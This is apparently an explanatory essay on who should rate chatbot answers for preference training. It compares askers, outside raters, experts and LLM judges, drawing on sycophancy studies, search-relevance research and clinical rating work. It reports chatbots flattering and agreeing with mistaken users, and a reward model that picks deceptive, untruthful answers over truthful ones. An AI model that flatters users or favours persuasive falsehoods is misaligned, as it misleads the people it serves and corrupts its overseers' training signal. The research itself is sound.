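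Prolific calculated odds ratios for an answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival, which is roughly a typical gap between two answers in this data. Two otherwise equal answers start at even odds, 1 to 1. Across all votes pooled, the more flattering answer had an odds ratio of 1.33, so it would win $1.33/2.33$, or about 57%, of the time. After adjusting for each model's overall strength, the ratio fell to 1.12, which gives a win rate of about 53%.

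The two figures differ because some models flatter more than others and also win or lose for other reasons. If one model both praises people more and explains things better than its rivals, it will win often, and a calculation on pooled votes will attribute some of the effect of its explanations to flattery. The adjusted calculation accounts for how often each model wins, then measures whether a model does better when its answer is the more flattering one. Since the pooled figure is higher, the more flattering models must have tended to win for some other reason. Prolific instead attributes the inflated figure to weak models that happen to be sycophantic, but this seems wrong because weak models lose more often, which would lower the pooled figure.

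The adjusted figure is the better estimate of how much people reward flattery itself. But a reward model trained on raw votes is normally given only the text of the answers and which one won, with no adjustment for which model wrote them. Prolific warns that it would learn the larger, unadjusted bonus.

The natural logarithm of an odds ratio is a difference in score, so these results can be put on the same scale as $b$. The adjusted odds ratio of 1.12 becomes 0.11 points, and the pooled ratio of 1.33 becomes 0.29. A one-standard-deviation lead in achieving the user's goal had an adjusted bonus of 0.25 points (an odds ratio of 1.28), so the same lead in flattery counted for a little under half as much. All three bonuses are far smaller than the 1.5 points invented for the person in the park. However, an answer that calls someone commendable and one that tells them they littered may be several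 standard deviations apart in flattery. If the effect keeps growing at the same rate, an answer three standard deviations more flattering would win about 58% of the time on the adjusted figure and 70% on the pooled one.

The votes also cover every kind of conversation, including ones that give the AI little chance to praise anybody, such as a request to convert a recipe from cups to grams. The average could therefore hide a much larger effect on personal advice or incorrect claims, which are the cases that matter for validation bias.

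A language model labeled the flattery, and it may have missed subtle cases or mislabeled deserved praise. Random errors of this kind would usually make the effect look smaller than it is. Prolific does not release the conversations, so other researchers can't rescore them. It also sells access to human raters, which gives it a commercial interest in finding that ordinary people have good taste. Its finding that they reward flattery goes against that interest, so it is probably more believable than a finding that they have good taste.

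Flattery may matter more as models improve, because a slight preference for praise is enough to decide the vote when two answers are almost equally good. Prolific found that substance's lead over surface shrank from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026, which it attributes to more contests between models of similar quality.

### How much agreement people want

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, looked for signs that people reward agreement and so give companies a reason to keep supplying more of it. They did not find this pressure. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning. Before some decisions they talked to an ordinary chatbot, and before others to one instructed to make them feel confident in their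 leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and slightly less enjoyable, by 0.03. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task, though this last difference could easily be chance. The choice took effect for a random 1% of participants. Using a newer model made more difference, with participants rating GPT-5.2 as 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o.

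Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. All of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations on average, but there was no significant trend toward more sycophancy among models released since 2024. This is weaker evidence about what users want because companies have been trying to reduce sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew an update for being sycophantic. The lack of a significant trend could mean that users aren't demanding more agreement or that developers are resisting that demand.

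These results don't contradict those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared an AI that approved of people with one that condemned them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an AI that mostly agreed with one that agreed even more. They didn't test a less agreeable chatbot, and they say existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. Naveed and Fain similarly found a penalty for disagreement but no clear bonus for extra flattery. The decisions were also mostly impersonal. Someone dividing $3 with a stranger has less pride at stake than someone asking whether they were a bad friend.

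Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested more personal requests and included the neutral version that Cheng and colleagues lacked. They made it by running ordinary replies through the model a second time to remove any validating language. In one of their studies, 500 people each described a situation they wanted advice on and talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels and in random order. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Many people therefore prefer active agreement to an answer that takes no side, as well as to criticism.

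Their reasons are useful for anyone designing a rating form. Those who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. A preference label would record each of these choices simply as a win.

Another of their studies suggests that ratings depend on what people are asked to rate. After discussing a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI, 391 people rated the kinds of support they had received. The sycophantic AI scored clearly higher on understanding and on recognising their strengths, but there was no significant difference on practical advice or new perspectives. So an asker may be a reasonable judge of whether an answer contained useful information, even if their overall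 vote favours the answer that took their side. This doesn't mean they can tell whether the information is correct.

All of these ratings came soon after a conversation, but Ibrahim and colleagues tested over three weeks whether people tire of constant agreement. Of 1,364 participants, some had twelve conversations each with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the rest had none. The conversations covered topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Throughout the study, people with the sycophantic AI rated their conversations as more helpful than people with the other AIs did, felt better afterwards and intended more strongly to follow the advice. They also felt increasingly understood, although the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. Users showed no sign of learning to discount the flattery, though three weeks is short compared with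 how long people use these products.

Over the three weeks, however, participants with the sycophantic AI reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small, and a vote on a single answer would never show it. Developers who ask for a rating straight after an answer also get it before the asker has had much chance to act on the advice. The café owner, for example, could better judge the praise for her plan after paying her first month's rent.

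## When outsiders rate on the asker's behalf

An outsider has no pride at stake in the café plan, but she has only a few lines of text to tell her what its owner wanted. People who test search engines have faced the same trade-off since the 1960s. To compare two engines, they collect a set of queries, have somebody mark the documents relevant to each one, and score the engines on how many relevant documents they return near the top. Relevance depends on what the searcher wanted, and the searcher often isn't available to mark the documents.

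### Gold, silver and bronze judges

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) sorts the people who do this marking into three classes. Gold judges wrote the topic, which is a query usually accompanied by a description of what the searcher wants, and are experts in the task behind it. Silver judges are experts in the task but did not write the topic, and bronze judges are neither experts nor the topic's writers. The study used material from TREC, a yearly search evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute. The insiders were science communicators at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the documents were CSIRO's own web pages (Balog, Thomas and colleagues, 2008, *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track*).

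Bailey and colleagues found low agreement between the three groups. When they scored search engines with each group's labels, the scores and rankings shifted by small but consistent amounts. Whether bronze judges can replace experts seems to have been a close call, because two versions of the paper's abstract disagree. In one, bronze judges "may not be able to substitute" for experts. In the other, which NIST lists under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), they may be able to, "with some caution". In both, gold judges are preferable. Clough, Sanderson and colleagues (2012) found in *Examining the Limits of Crowdsourcing for Relevance Assessment* that labels from non-experts could separate good engines from bad ones but were less effective at telling the best ones apart.

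The three classes leave out a fourth kind of person, who asked the question and is not an expert.

| | Expert in the task | Not an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the question | Gold | (no name) |
| Did not ask | Silver | Bronze |

Many chatbot users belong in the empty cell. The café owner knows what she wants from her business but not how to cost it, while an accountant who reads her plan knows how to cost it but not what she wants. Gold judges have both kinds of knowledge, so researchers understandably prefer them. For many chatbot requests there is no gold judge to hire, and a company has to choose which kind of knowledge to give up. Comparing gold with bronze doesn't help much with that choice, because bronze judges lack both kinds.

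A Google experiment from 2013 comes closer, because it used ordinary people's own searches. Chouldechova and Mease showed people two pages of search results side by side and asked which was better. *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments* (Sakai, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who had made the query were more reliable at choosing the better page than people who had not. The setup looks a lot like a preference pair, and the result favours the asker. But search results rarely comment on the searcher's conduct, so there was little flattery to sway the searchers.

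### Telling the outsider what the asker wanted

Outsiders do better when the asker explains her search. For *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics* (2016), Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues asked twenty people at the University of Sheffield to describe two real searches each. Every participant judged documents for their own searches and for other people's. When judging for others, participants knew less about the topics, cared less about them and took longer, but they largely agreed with the person who had asked.

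The descriptions probably account for much of this success. Each searcher wrote down the purpose of the search and what would count as a relevant page. One person who wanted to know what led to the 2008 recession specified that pages covering only the recession itself were not relevant. Chatbot users seldom write such descriptions. Even a written description is never complete, as *Mix and Match* (2018) points out, so an outsider still has less information than the person who wrote it.

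After seeing Bailey and colleagues' results, the TREC organisers tried another kind of help. The 2008 topics were emails that members of the public had sent to CSIRO, and the organisers gave outside judges the replies that CSIRO staff had sent. It then made little difference which outsider's labels the organisers used to rank the engines. No CSIRO staff judged documents that year, so nobody could check whether the replies had brought the outsiders' judgments closer to those of insiders.

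For preference data, the equivalent would be a sentence or two from the asker about what she needed. If the person with the broken boiler had added "this is going to my landlord", a contractor could have noticed that the shorter email left out the most important paragraph. Adding a note like this takes the asker a few seconds, much less time than rating the answers herself.

### When the asker changes her mind

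Search researchers usually count any disagreement with a gold judge as the outsider's mistake. Sakai and colleagues were unusually well placed to check this because they were the gold judges. They wrote the topics for a new test collection and judged 10,333 pairs of topics and documents, and two outsiders also judged each pair. Agreement was moderate. *Corrected Evaluation Results of the NTCIR WWW-2, WWW-3, and WWW-4 English Subtasks* (2022) reports a weighted kappa (which allows partial credit for near misses) of 0.440 with one group of outsiders and 0.495 with the other.

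The outsiders were the more generous judges. Sakai and colleagues rechecked documents that they had rejected but the outsiders had marked relevant. They decided that almost half were relevant after all, having missed something the first time.

That figure probably makes the outsiders look somewhat better than they were. Sakai and colleagues rechecked disagreements in only one direction, so a change of mind could only favour the outsiders. They also knew that someone else had disagreed, and the figure covers only disputed documents. Even so, it means a company shouldn't automatically side with either the asker or the outsider when they disagree.

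A second look could be useful for chatbot answers too. If an outsider marks down the café answer for leaving out the rent, the owner may well agree once somebody points this out, but if the outsider marks it down for accepting the closed Sundays, she will presumably stand by her choice. Her response would help to separate a mistake she missed from a preference the outsider didn't share. But nobody seems to have tried this with flattering answers, and it is harder to admit that a plan has a flaw than to admit having skimmed a web page.

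Sakai and colleagues also concluded that raters' motivation and training may matter more than whether they wrote the topic. That is encouraging for a company that can only hire outsiders, as long as it chooses them for motivation and training rather than the lowest price.

### Why stable rankings don't make labels safe for training

Search researchers have accepted low agreement between judges for decades, largely because of a result that Ellen Voorhees published in 1998. People differed in what they judged relevant, but this hardly affected which search systems scored best, as Soboroff (2024) recalls in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. Her judges had an overlap of between 0.301 and 0.494, according to *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), meaning that all the judges being compared agreed on only about 30% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them had marked relevant.

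The pattern still holds for modern systems. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had eight search researchers, two per query, re-judge passages from a widely used 2019 TREC collection (DL'19). The queries came with no description of what the searcher wanted, and the judges used four grades of relevance. Overlap fell to 0.15. Yet the ranking of systems under the new labels correlated at 0.897 with the original (Kendall's tau, where 1 means an identical order), so about 95% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order. Sakai and colleagues note that the original judges on this TREC track did not write the queries either, so the study shows how much outsiders differ from one another but leaves open how far any of them were from the people who had asked.

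Rankings change little despite this much disagreement because a system's score is an average over many queries. A strict judge lowers every system's score on a query, while mistakes by a careless judge help some systems and hurt others, and these effects mostly cancel out across queries.

It matters who labels preference data because a reward model learns from the individual labels, and a bias that barely changes an average can still teach it something bad. Suppose two assistants answer the same 100 requests, and in 10 of them the asker is mistaken. The better assistant corrects the asker in all 10, while the other agrees. On the remaining 90 requests, the better assistant wins 60 times. Raters without validation bias would prefer the corrections, so it would win 70 to 30 overall. Raters who always side with a mistaken asker would reverse all 10 of those labels, and it would still win 60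 to 40. The better assistant ranks first either way, but the second set of labels contains ten examples of agreement beating correction and none of the reverse.

Parry and colleagues found a hint of this problem in search. Some systems did much worse under the new labels, and those whose rank changed a lot included large language models and systems trained to imitate them. The researchers suspect that developers, by repeatedly improving their systems against the same test, had fitted them to the original judges' particular opinions, a problem that a stable overall ranking can hide.

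A company can sometimes correct an average for raters' mistakes without knowing which labels are wrong. Goldberg, Trotman and colleagues (2018), in *Further Insights on Drawing Sound Conclusions from Noisy Judgments*, have gold judges recheck a sample of the bronze judges' work, to estimate how often the bronze judges are right. Let $g$ be the true share of relevant results and $j$ the share that bronze judges mark relevant. If they recognise a relevant result with probability $r$ and an irrelevant one with probability $n$, then

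$$j = r\,g + (1-n)(1-g), \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{j-(1-n)}{r+n-1}$$

If bronze judges mark 60% of results relevant, and the recheck shows that they correctly label 90% of relevant results and 70% of irrelevant ones, the true share of relevant results is $(0.6-0.3)/(0.9-0.3)$, or 50%. When Goldberg and colleagues applied their corrections to eBay's product search, an apparently significant difference between two ranking methods disappeared.

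This is a good way to correct a score, but it doesn't identify which of the bronze judges' labels are wrong, and a company would want to keep those labels out of training. It also depends on the gold judges being right. If the gold judge is an asker with a mistaken belief, the correction would move the average toward her mistake.

### Using a few askers to choose an AI judge

*Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft uses a limited number of askers' labels to choose an LLM judge for its search engine, Bing. Real searchers, some of them employees and contractors doing their normal work and others members of the public, tag results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search. Microsoft then tries out different language models and instructions, and keeps the combination whose labels best match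 the searchers'. That LLM judge labels results at scale, and every week trained assessors relabel a sample of its work to check whether anything has shifted.

Compared with a typical crowdworker, the LLM judge was 28% more accurate at predicting what searchers preferred, Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate, and its best crowdworkers were 19% more accurate. The LLM judge also cost about a twentieth as much as the typical crowdworker. These figures come from Bing's private data, so outsiders can't reproduce them, but Microsoft has relied on the method for most of its offline testing since late 2022.

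The searchers' labels matter because an LLM judge is sensitive to its instructions. In a test on public TREC data, Thomas and colleagues compared 32 versions of the instructions, and the judge's agreement (kappa) with the people who had written the topics ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. When they reworded the version with the highest kappa 42 times without changing what it asked for, kappa still ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. Asking the judge to score topic and trustworthiness separately before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking it to imagine five different raters lowered kappa by 0.13. These effects would have been hard to predict, and measuring them required labels from the original askers.

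Better labels also improved the search engine itself. When Microsoft retrained parts of Bing's ranking system on the new labels and changed nothing else, results improved by about as much as they normally would in six months. According to Thomas and colleagues, extra labels from the old source could not have done this. Some people type the name of a site because they want to go there. Crowdworkers who don't realise this will fail to reward the engine for returning the site, and more labels from the same workers will contain the same mistake.

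Soboroff advises against using AI judges to create the labels for TREC-style search evaluations at all. Thomas and colleagues themselves warn that engineers may fit a search engine to the AI judge's quirks, although they had not yet seen any sign of this.

The Bing method efficiently reproduces whatever the asker prefers, which is a more basic problem for chatbots. If a company used it on votes about personal advice, it would select the AI judge that best predicted the litterer's choice of the answer calling them commendable, then copy that choice across millions of labels. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that real searchers "can still be swayed by distracting captions or unreliable results". The method would be safer if askers judged only what they know best, such as whether an answer dealt with their actual problem. The company could then test the AI judge's factual accuracy on questions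 with known answers.

### Reading someone else's feelings

Some requests depend on how the asker feels, and outsiders are poor at guessing this. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions each post expressed, or marked it "neutral". Six outsiders and five AI models also labelled each post. Three of the outsiders shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed in at least two of these.

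Majority votes among the human outsiders and among the AI models agreed with the authors' own labels at kappas between 0 and 0.45, depending on the emotion. On average across emotions, outsiders from a similar background picked up 29% of what the authors had reported, those from a different background 24%, and the AI models 50%. All three groups were about equally unreliable when they named an emotion, since the author had marked it less than 40% of the time.

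Part of this comes from the long list, because an author who marks "grief" and a rater who marks "sadness" count as disagreeing. Li and colleagues also asked about feelings, not about which of two replies the author would have wanted, so raters who named the wrong emotion might still have picked the right reply. Still, raters judging on the asker's behalf often rely on this kind of guess. For example, a man who writes that he has decided to skip his sister's wedding may want reassurance, or he may hope someone will talk him out of it. A rater who wrongly assumes he wants reassurance will reward validation he never asked for.

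This affects simulated first-party labels most, because the worker's job is to imagine being the asker. A rater who only has to judge whether the advice is sound can do that without knowing how the asker feels. An AI judge that is better at detecting those feelings could use this advantage to recognise when the asker needs a gentle correction, but it could also use it to prefer whatever would please them.

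### Raters who cannot check the facts

An outsider with no stake in an answer can read the request correctly and still choose the answer that agrees with a mistaken asker, because she doesn't know that answer is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), using 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment. Crowdworkers then chose between an answer that argued convincingly for the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. Five people judged each pair, giving 1,330 comparisons. None of them was the user, and they were told not to look anything up.

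The crowdworkers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Sharma and colleagues measured difficulty by how likely Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, rated each misconception to be true. Some choices of the agreeing answer may not have been mistakes, since the researchers admit that a few of the "misconceptions" might be true. One of them, that centrifugal force acts outwards on rotating objects, is how physicists describe the forces from the point of view of someone rotating with the object.

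In the earlier formula, these raters' problem was with $q$, the merits of the answers, not with $b$, the extra weight for agreeableness. Suppose the truthful answer is one point better, but the false one is so well argued that it looks half a point better to a rater who can't check. Even with $b = 0$, she will choose the false one 62% of the time. That is the same rate as for the biased asker in the park, and a reward model trained on the rater's labels would learn the same preference.

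Sharma and colleagues also tested the misconceptions on the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This reward model, which had learned partly from human preferences, scored the false answer above a bare "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time, though it may have been penalising the bare denial for being unhelpful. The comparison with a full explanation is more informative. The reward model usually scored the truthful explanation higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time.

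They then generated 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model instructed to deceive, and used the reward model to pick the best. Among the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the winning answers failed to refute the false claim. An ideal scorer that always picked a truthful answer when there was one would have cut this to about 25%, so for roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, the reward model picked an untruthful answer when a truthful one was available. Picking answers this way did make them more truthful overall, but much less than it could have.

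Claude 2 is obsolete, but people are no better now at spotting a false claim they aren't allowed to look up. The test was harsher than everyday rating in one respect, because the researchers had told a model to write false answers that would fool people and then selected the most persuasive. Ordinary flattery is usually less convincing. Sharma and colleagues expected outside raters to give more reliable labels, which seems likely, but nobody who held the misconceptions rated the answers, so the experiment can't show how much using outsiders helped.

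Raters also missed what was wrong in an earlier study of search. Clough and colleagues compared two search engines for the UK's National Archives, using 48 popular queries. One was clearly better, and both an expert from the Archives and 73 crowdworkers ranked it first. But when asked how satisfied they would be with the results, the expert gave the better engine 3.90 out of 5 and the worse one 2.60, while the crowdworkers gave them 4.18 and 4.08. The crowdworkers had a short description of what each searcher wanted, but they seem to have lacked the knowledge to notice that the worse results were poor.

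When the crowdworkers disagreed more about a query, their average score also tended to be further from the expert's, with a correlation of 0.54. A company could therefore use disagreement among outsiders to decide which answers to send to someone who knows the subject, instead of discarding the most disputed pairs as HelpSteer3's filter did. This would catch many doubtful labels, but it would miss cases where all five raters agree because they believe the same myth.

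## Choosing expert or lay raters

An accountant who asks a chatbot about her own tax return is both the asker and an expert, while a crowdworker who rates the answer is neither. Hiring an outsider to rate the answer removes the asker's stake in it but doesn't add any knowledge of tax. A company therefore has to decide whether raters should be experts separately from whether they should be the people who asked. Search researchers combine these two qualities when they class judges as gold, silver or bronze.

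Expertise could help in two ways. First, it could improve a rater's estimate of $q$, the merits of the answer in the earlier formula. An accountant, for example, can see that the café plan has left out the rent. Second, it could help a rater see $a$, how agreeable the answer is. Someone trained in counselling may notice that a kind reply has quietly accepted the asker's side of a quarrel. A rater who misses this agreement can't mark it down, even if she dislikes flattery.

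An "expert" rater's knowledge is worth checking. For example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) counts 58 raters as "expert-level" because most were graduate students.

### Agreement in a warm tone

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice this kind of agreement. They divided emotional support into three behaviours, which can all appear in one reply. Suppose a woman writes that a friend ignored her at a party. A reply can *Soothe* her by saying it makes sense that she felt hurt, *Reframe* the event by suggesting that the friend may have had a bad day, or *Endorse* her interpretation by telling her that the friend clearly doesn't respect her.

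Each behaviour had three components, and raters marked each one as present or absent before scoring its strength. The components of Endorse were stating the asker's guesses about motives or outcomes as fact, agreeing with her about who was to blame, and intensifying the emotion.

Chi and colleagues took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums for venting and advice and had GPT-5.6 reply to each one three times, once with no special instructions, once after being told it was "a close friend" of the poster, and once after being told it was the poster's "licensed therapist". Two LLM judges from other companies then scored nearly 9,000 replies. Both roles made the replies more soothing, but the friend endorsed more and reframed less than the model without instructions, while the therapist did the opposite. The share of replies that stated guesses as fact was 13 percentage points higher for the friend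 than for the therapist, and the share that agreed about blame was 7 points higher. The friend was no more likely to make the exchange more heated, so a reader couldn't rely on heated language as a warning.

In the test of lay raters, 94 American adults used a simplified version of the same checklist to rate 90 of these replies, and about three people rated each one. Two raters from a university counselling programme had independently marked 60 of the replies. Where both had marked a component of Endorse as present, the lay majority found it in 18 of 30 cases, or 60% (95% confidence interval 42 to 75%). Where both had marked it as absent, the lay majority agreed in 86% of cases. Lay raters found 86% of the Soothe cases and 67% of the Reframe cases that both counselling raters had marked as present.

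These rates make lay raters a poor filter for deciding what an expert should see. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of a company's 1,000 checks involve real endorsement. The lay majority would find 180 of them, miss 120 and wrongly flag 98 other checks. If the company sent only the flagged replies to a counsellor, she would never see the 120 that the lay raters missed.

Ordinary raters may well miss more than this. The lay raters in the study had a checklist with instructions to look for endorsement, which a normal preference form lacks, and the 30 cases included only those that both trained raters had spotted.

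However, the trained raters are not a very reliable standard. Their agreement with one another (kappa) was 0.80 on Soothe and 0.69 on Reframe but only 0.40 on Endorse, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The lay raters' average score for Endorse matched the trained raters' average about as well, at 0.41. Averages are steadier than individual scores, so this doesn't make three laypeople as good as a counsellor, but the advantage of training looks smaller than it does from the 60% figure alone. Single lay raters hardly agreed with one another on Endorse (0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so a company that relies on laypeople for this needs several of them to rate each reply.

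The LLM judges came closer to the trained raters' average, at 0.63 and 0.65. Averaging helped here too, as did the choice of replies. Chi and colleagues deliberately picked some with high Endorse scores and some with low ones, and such a mix is easier to agree on than a set of similar replies.

Lay raters found the three versions about equally helpful, giving the friend version 2.87 out of 4, the therapist version 2.78 and the version without instructions 2.73. Chi and colleagues see this as a blind spot in preference ratings. The similar ratings are weaker evidence than the missed cases, because the friend and therapist versions often endorsed to a similar degree when replying to the same post. Comparing ratings of replies with and without endorsement would be a more direct test.

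Despite the paper's title, no asker took part. The lay raters read strangers' posts, so the study can't show whether the writers would have noticed more or less. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsement is not always a fault. If the friend at the party really was cruel, agreeing about the blame could be warranted.

Trained raters are more dependable when the wording of a reply settles the question. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had three communication experts rate 200 supportive conversations. The experts' median kappa was 0.58 across all the questions, but it was 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice and 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings. An LLM judge agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with one another, and crowdworkers were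 less reliable. A counsellor can therefore probably tell whether a reply states a guess about the friend's motives as fact, but she will find it harder to tell whether the guess is wrong, because she wasn't at the party.

### What experts and crowdworkers disagree about

MultiPref, a public preference dataset, comes close to isolating the effect of expertise. Two crowdworkers and two experts labelled each of its 10,461 comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) describes the experts as subject specialists who had passed a screening. Most of the requests came from real chatbot users, so both groups were rating answers to other people's requests.

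Jha found that the two experts on a comparison gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so he compared experts with crowdworkers on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these, including cases where one group called a tie, and they chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

That 9.2% is about 265 comparisons, or 2.5% of the whole dataset. Jha regards it as a minimum, because the items people agree on tend to be easier. But some reversals would also appear if four people with the same training were split into two pairs. In this data, the choice between an expert and a crowdworker seems to matter less than which individual does the rating.

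What raters disagree about helps explain this. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that raters clearly diverged on about 39% of MultiPref's comparisons, and they examined a sample of these by hand. Answer length played a part in 38% of the sample, formatting in 20%, an unclear request in 20% and errors in only 14%, with some comparisons having several causes. The study did not separate experts from crowdworkers, but expertise wouldn't settle most of these disputes. For example, one user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long. Knowing more about metals wouldn't help a rater decide which length is right.

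So a company that hires experts for general preference labels will pay them to judge a lot of matters of taste. Still, the 14% probably understates how often experts could help, because an error that all four raters miss causes no disagreement. MultiPref's raters also judged truthfulness separately from helpfulness and harmlessness, as *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes. Comparing the two groups on truthfulness alone would better show what the experts add.

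Jha also had three AI models judge a sample of the comparisons. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, whereas Chi and colleagues' LLM judges agreed fairly well with the trained raters. This may be because Chi and colleagues gave their judges a long checklist with an example for every score, while Jha's judges gave an overall preference. So an LLM judge may be a reasonable substitute for an expert on a specific question but not on overall preference.

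### Experts against askers on Chatbot Arena

In MultiPref, nobody rated an answer to their own question, but an early check of Chatbot Arena votes compared experts with the people who had asked. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the ranking method, graduate students at Berkeley relabelled 160 randomly chosen contests between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each contest.

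The students agreed with the visitors 73 to 83% of the time. Against the weakest model, the two students agreed with each other 90% of the time and with the visitors about 75%. Against the stronger of the two rivals, these figures were 79% and 78%. The visitors also voted for GPT-4 Turbo less often than the students did. Against the weakest model, for example, they chose it 81% of the time, compared with 87 and 89% for the students. Brand loyalty can't account for the visitors' lower support, because they see the models' names only after voting, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains.

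The paper attributes most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. That is plausible, since models of that period made many errors. But the students differed from the visitors in several ways. They had no stake in the request, may have known more, and had instructions to look things up. Those instructions could explain much of the result, and giving them costs less than hiring experts. The crowdworkers who judged common misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues had been told *not* to look anything up, and a search engine would have exposed many of those false claims.

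The visitors may also have been right in some of the disputed cases, because a student with a search engine can spot a wrong date but can't look up why the visitor wanted the answer.

### Clinicians who disagree

Expert raters are most appealing where a bad answer could do serious harm, but they don't always agree there either. VERA-MH, a test from the mental health company Spring Health, assesses how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide. In an early round, 15 clinicians rated 75 simulated conversations after limited training, and pairs of clinicians gave different ratings 57% of the time (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025, *VERA-MH Concept Paper*).

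The company then trained six clinicians and gave them a form with 30 specific items. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on 90 new conversations. Training alone doesn't explain this agreement, because the scoring guide had also changed, and *VERA-MH* (2026) says that narrower questions helped. Even so, the three clinicians rating each conversation didn't all agree on a quarter of the judgments. When two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm".

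Three psychiatrists agreed much less in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). After practising together for 90 minutes, they rated 360 AI replies on eight qualities. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. They disagreed more about replies concerning suicide and self-harm than about those concerning attention disorders.

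Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were each applying their own standard consistently. On whether a reply respected the limits of AI, one gave high marks only if it reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it recommended professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The more lenient psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4 out of 5, and the stricter one gave 163 of those a 2, for an average of 3 that reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

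Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement can't resolve this kind of disagreement, but this seems only partly right. All three psychiatrists could presumably agree on whether a reply contains the reminder. Whether it should contain one is a decision about how the assistant behaves, and a company shouldn't leave that decision to whichever psychiatrist it hired.

### Cost and coverage

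For *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), people reviewed 1,000 conversations with ten replies each, which took roughly 80 to 170 hours. This kind of review is practical for a test but not for a large training set. At the Berkeley students' pace of three to five minutes each, the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected for Llama 2 would take about 70,000 to 117,000 hours.

Specialists also cover only a small part of what people ask. *Chatbot Arena* sorted the site's requests into 600 topics, and the largest topic made up about 1% of the total. HelpSteer3's specialist raters handled science, code and languages, which leaves out everyday requests such as those about a café, a landlord or a sister's wedding.

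When expert time is limited, experts can help write the criteria and leave the rating to lay raters. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinicians helped write the criteria for judging replies to people with symptoms of psychosis, and non-specialist raters applied them with substantial agreement. Agreement among these raters doesn't prove that clinicians would have given the same ratings, so a company would still want a clinician to check a sample.

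### Accurate advice that people reject

When expert and lay raters disagree about a fact, the lay answer can depend heavily on which laypeople a company asks. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026) interviewed people who worked at a large campus in Bangalore. They chose three treatments that Indian patients often receive against medical guidelines: antibiotics for a cold, antidiarrhoeal medicine for a small child, and an injection for a tension headache. For each, participants read two conversations, one ending with the customary treatment and the other with the guideline treatment, and said which advice they would accept.

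Of the first 100 people, 54% mostly chose the customary treatment, which is not significantly different from an even split. But 64% of those with a university degree mostly chose the guideline advice, compared with 28% of those with no education beyond school. A company could therefore reverse the majority label on antibiotics for a cold by recruiting from a different part of the same campus. General education was also a poor substitute for medical knowledge, since 36% of the graduates mostly chose the customary treatment.

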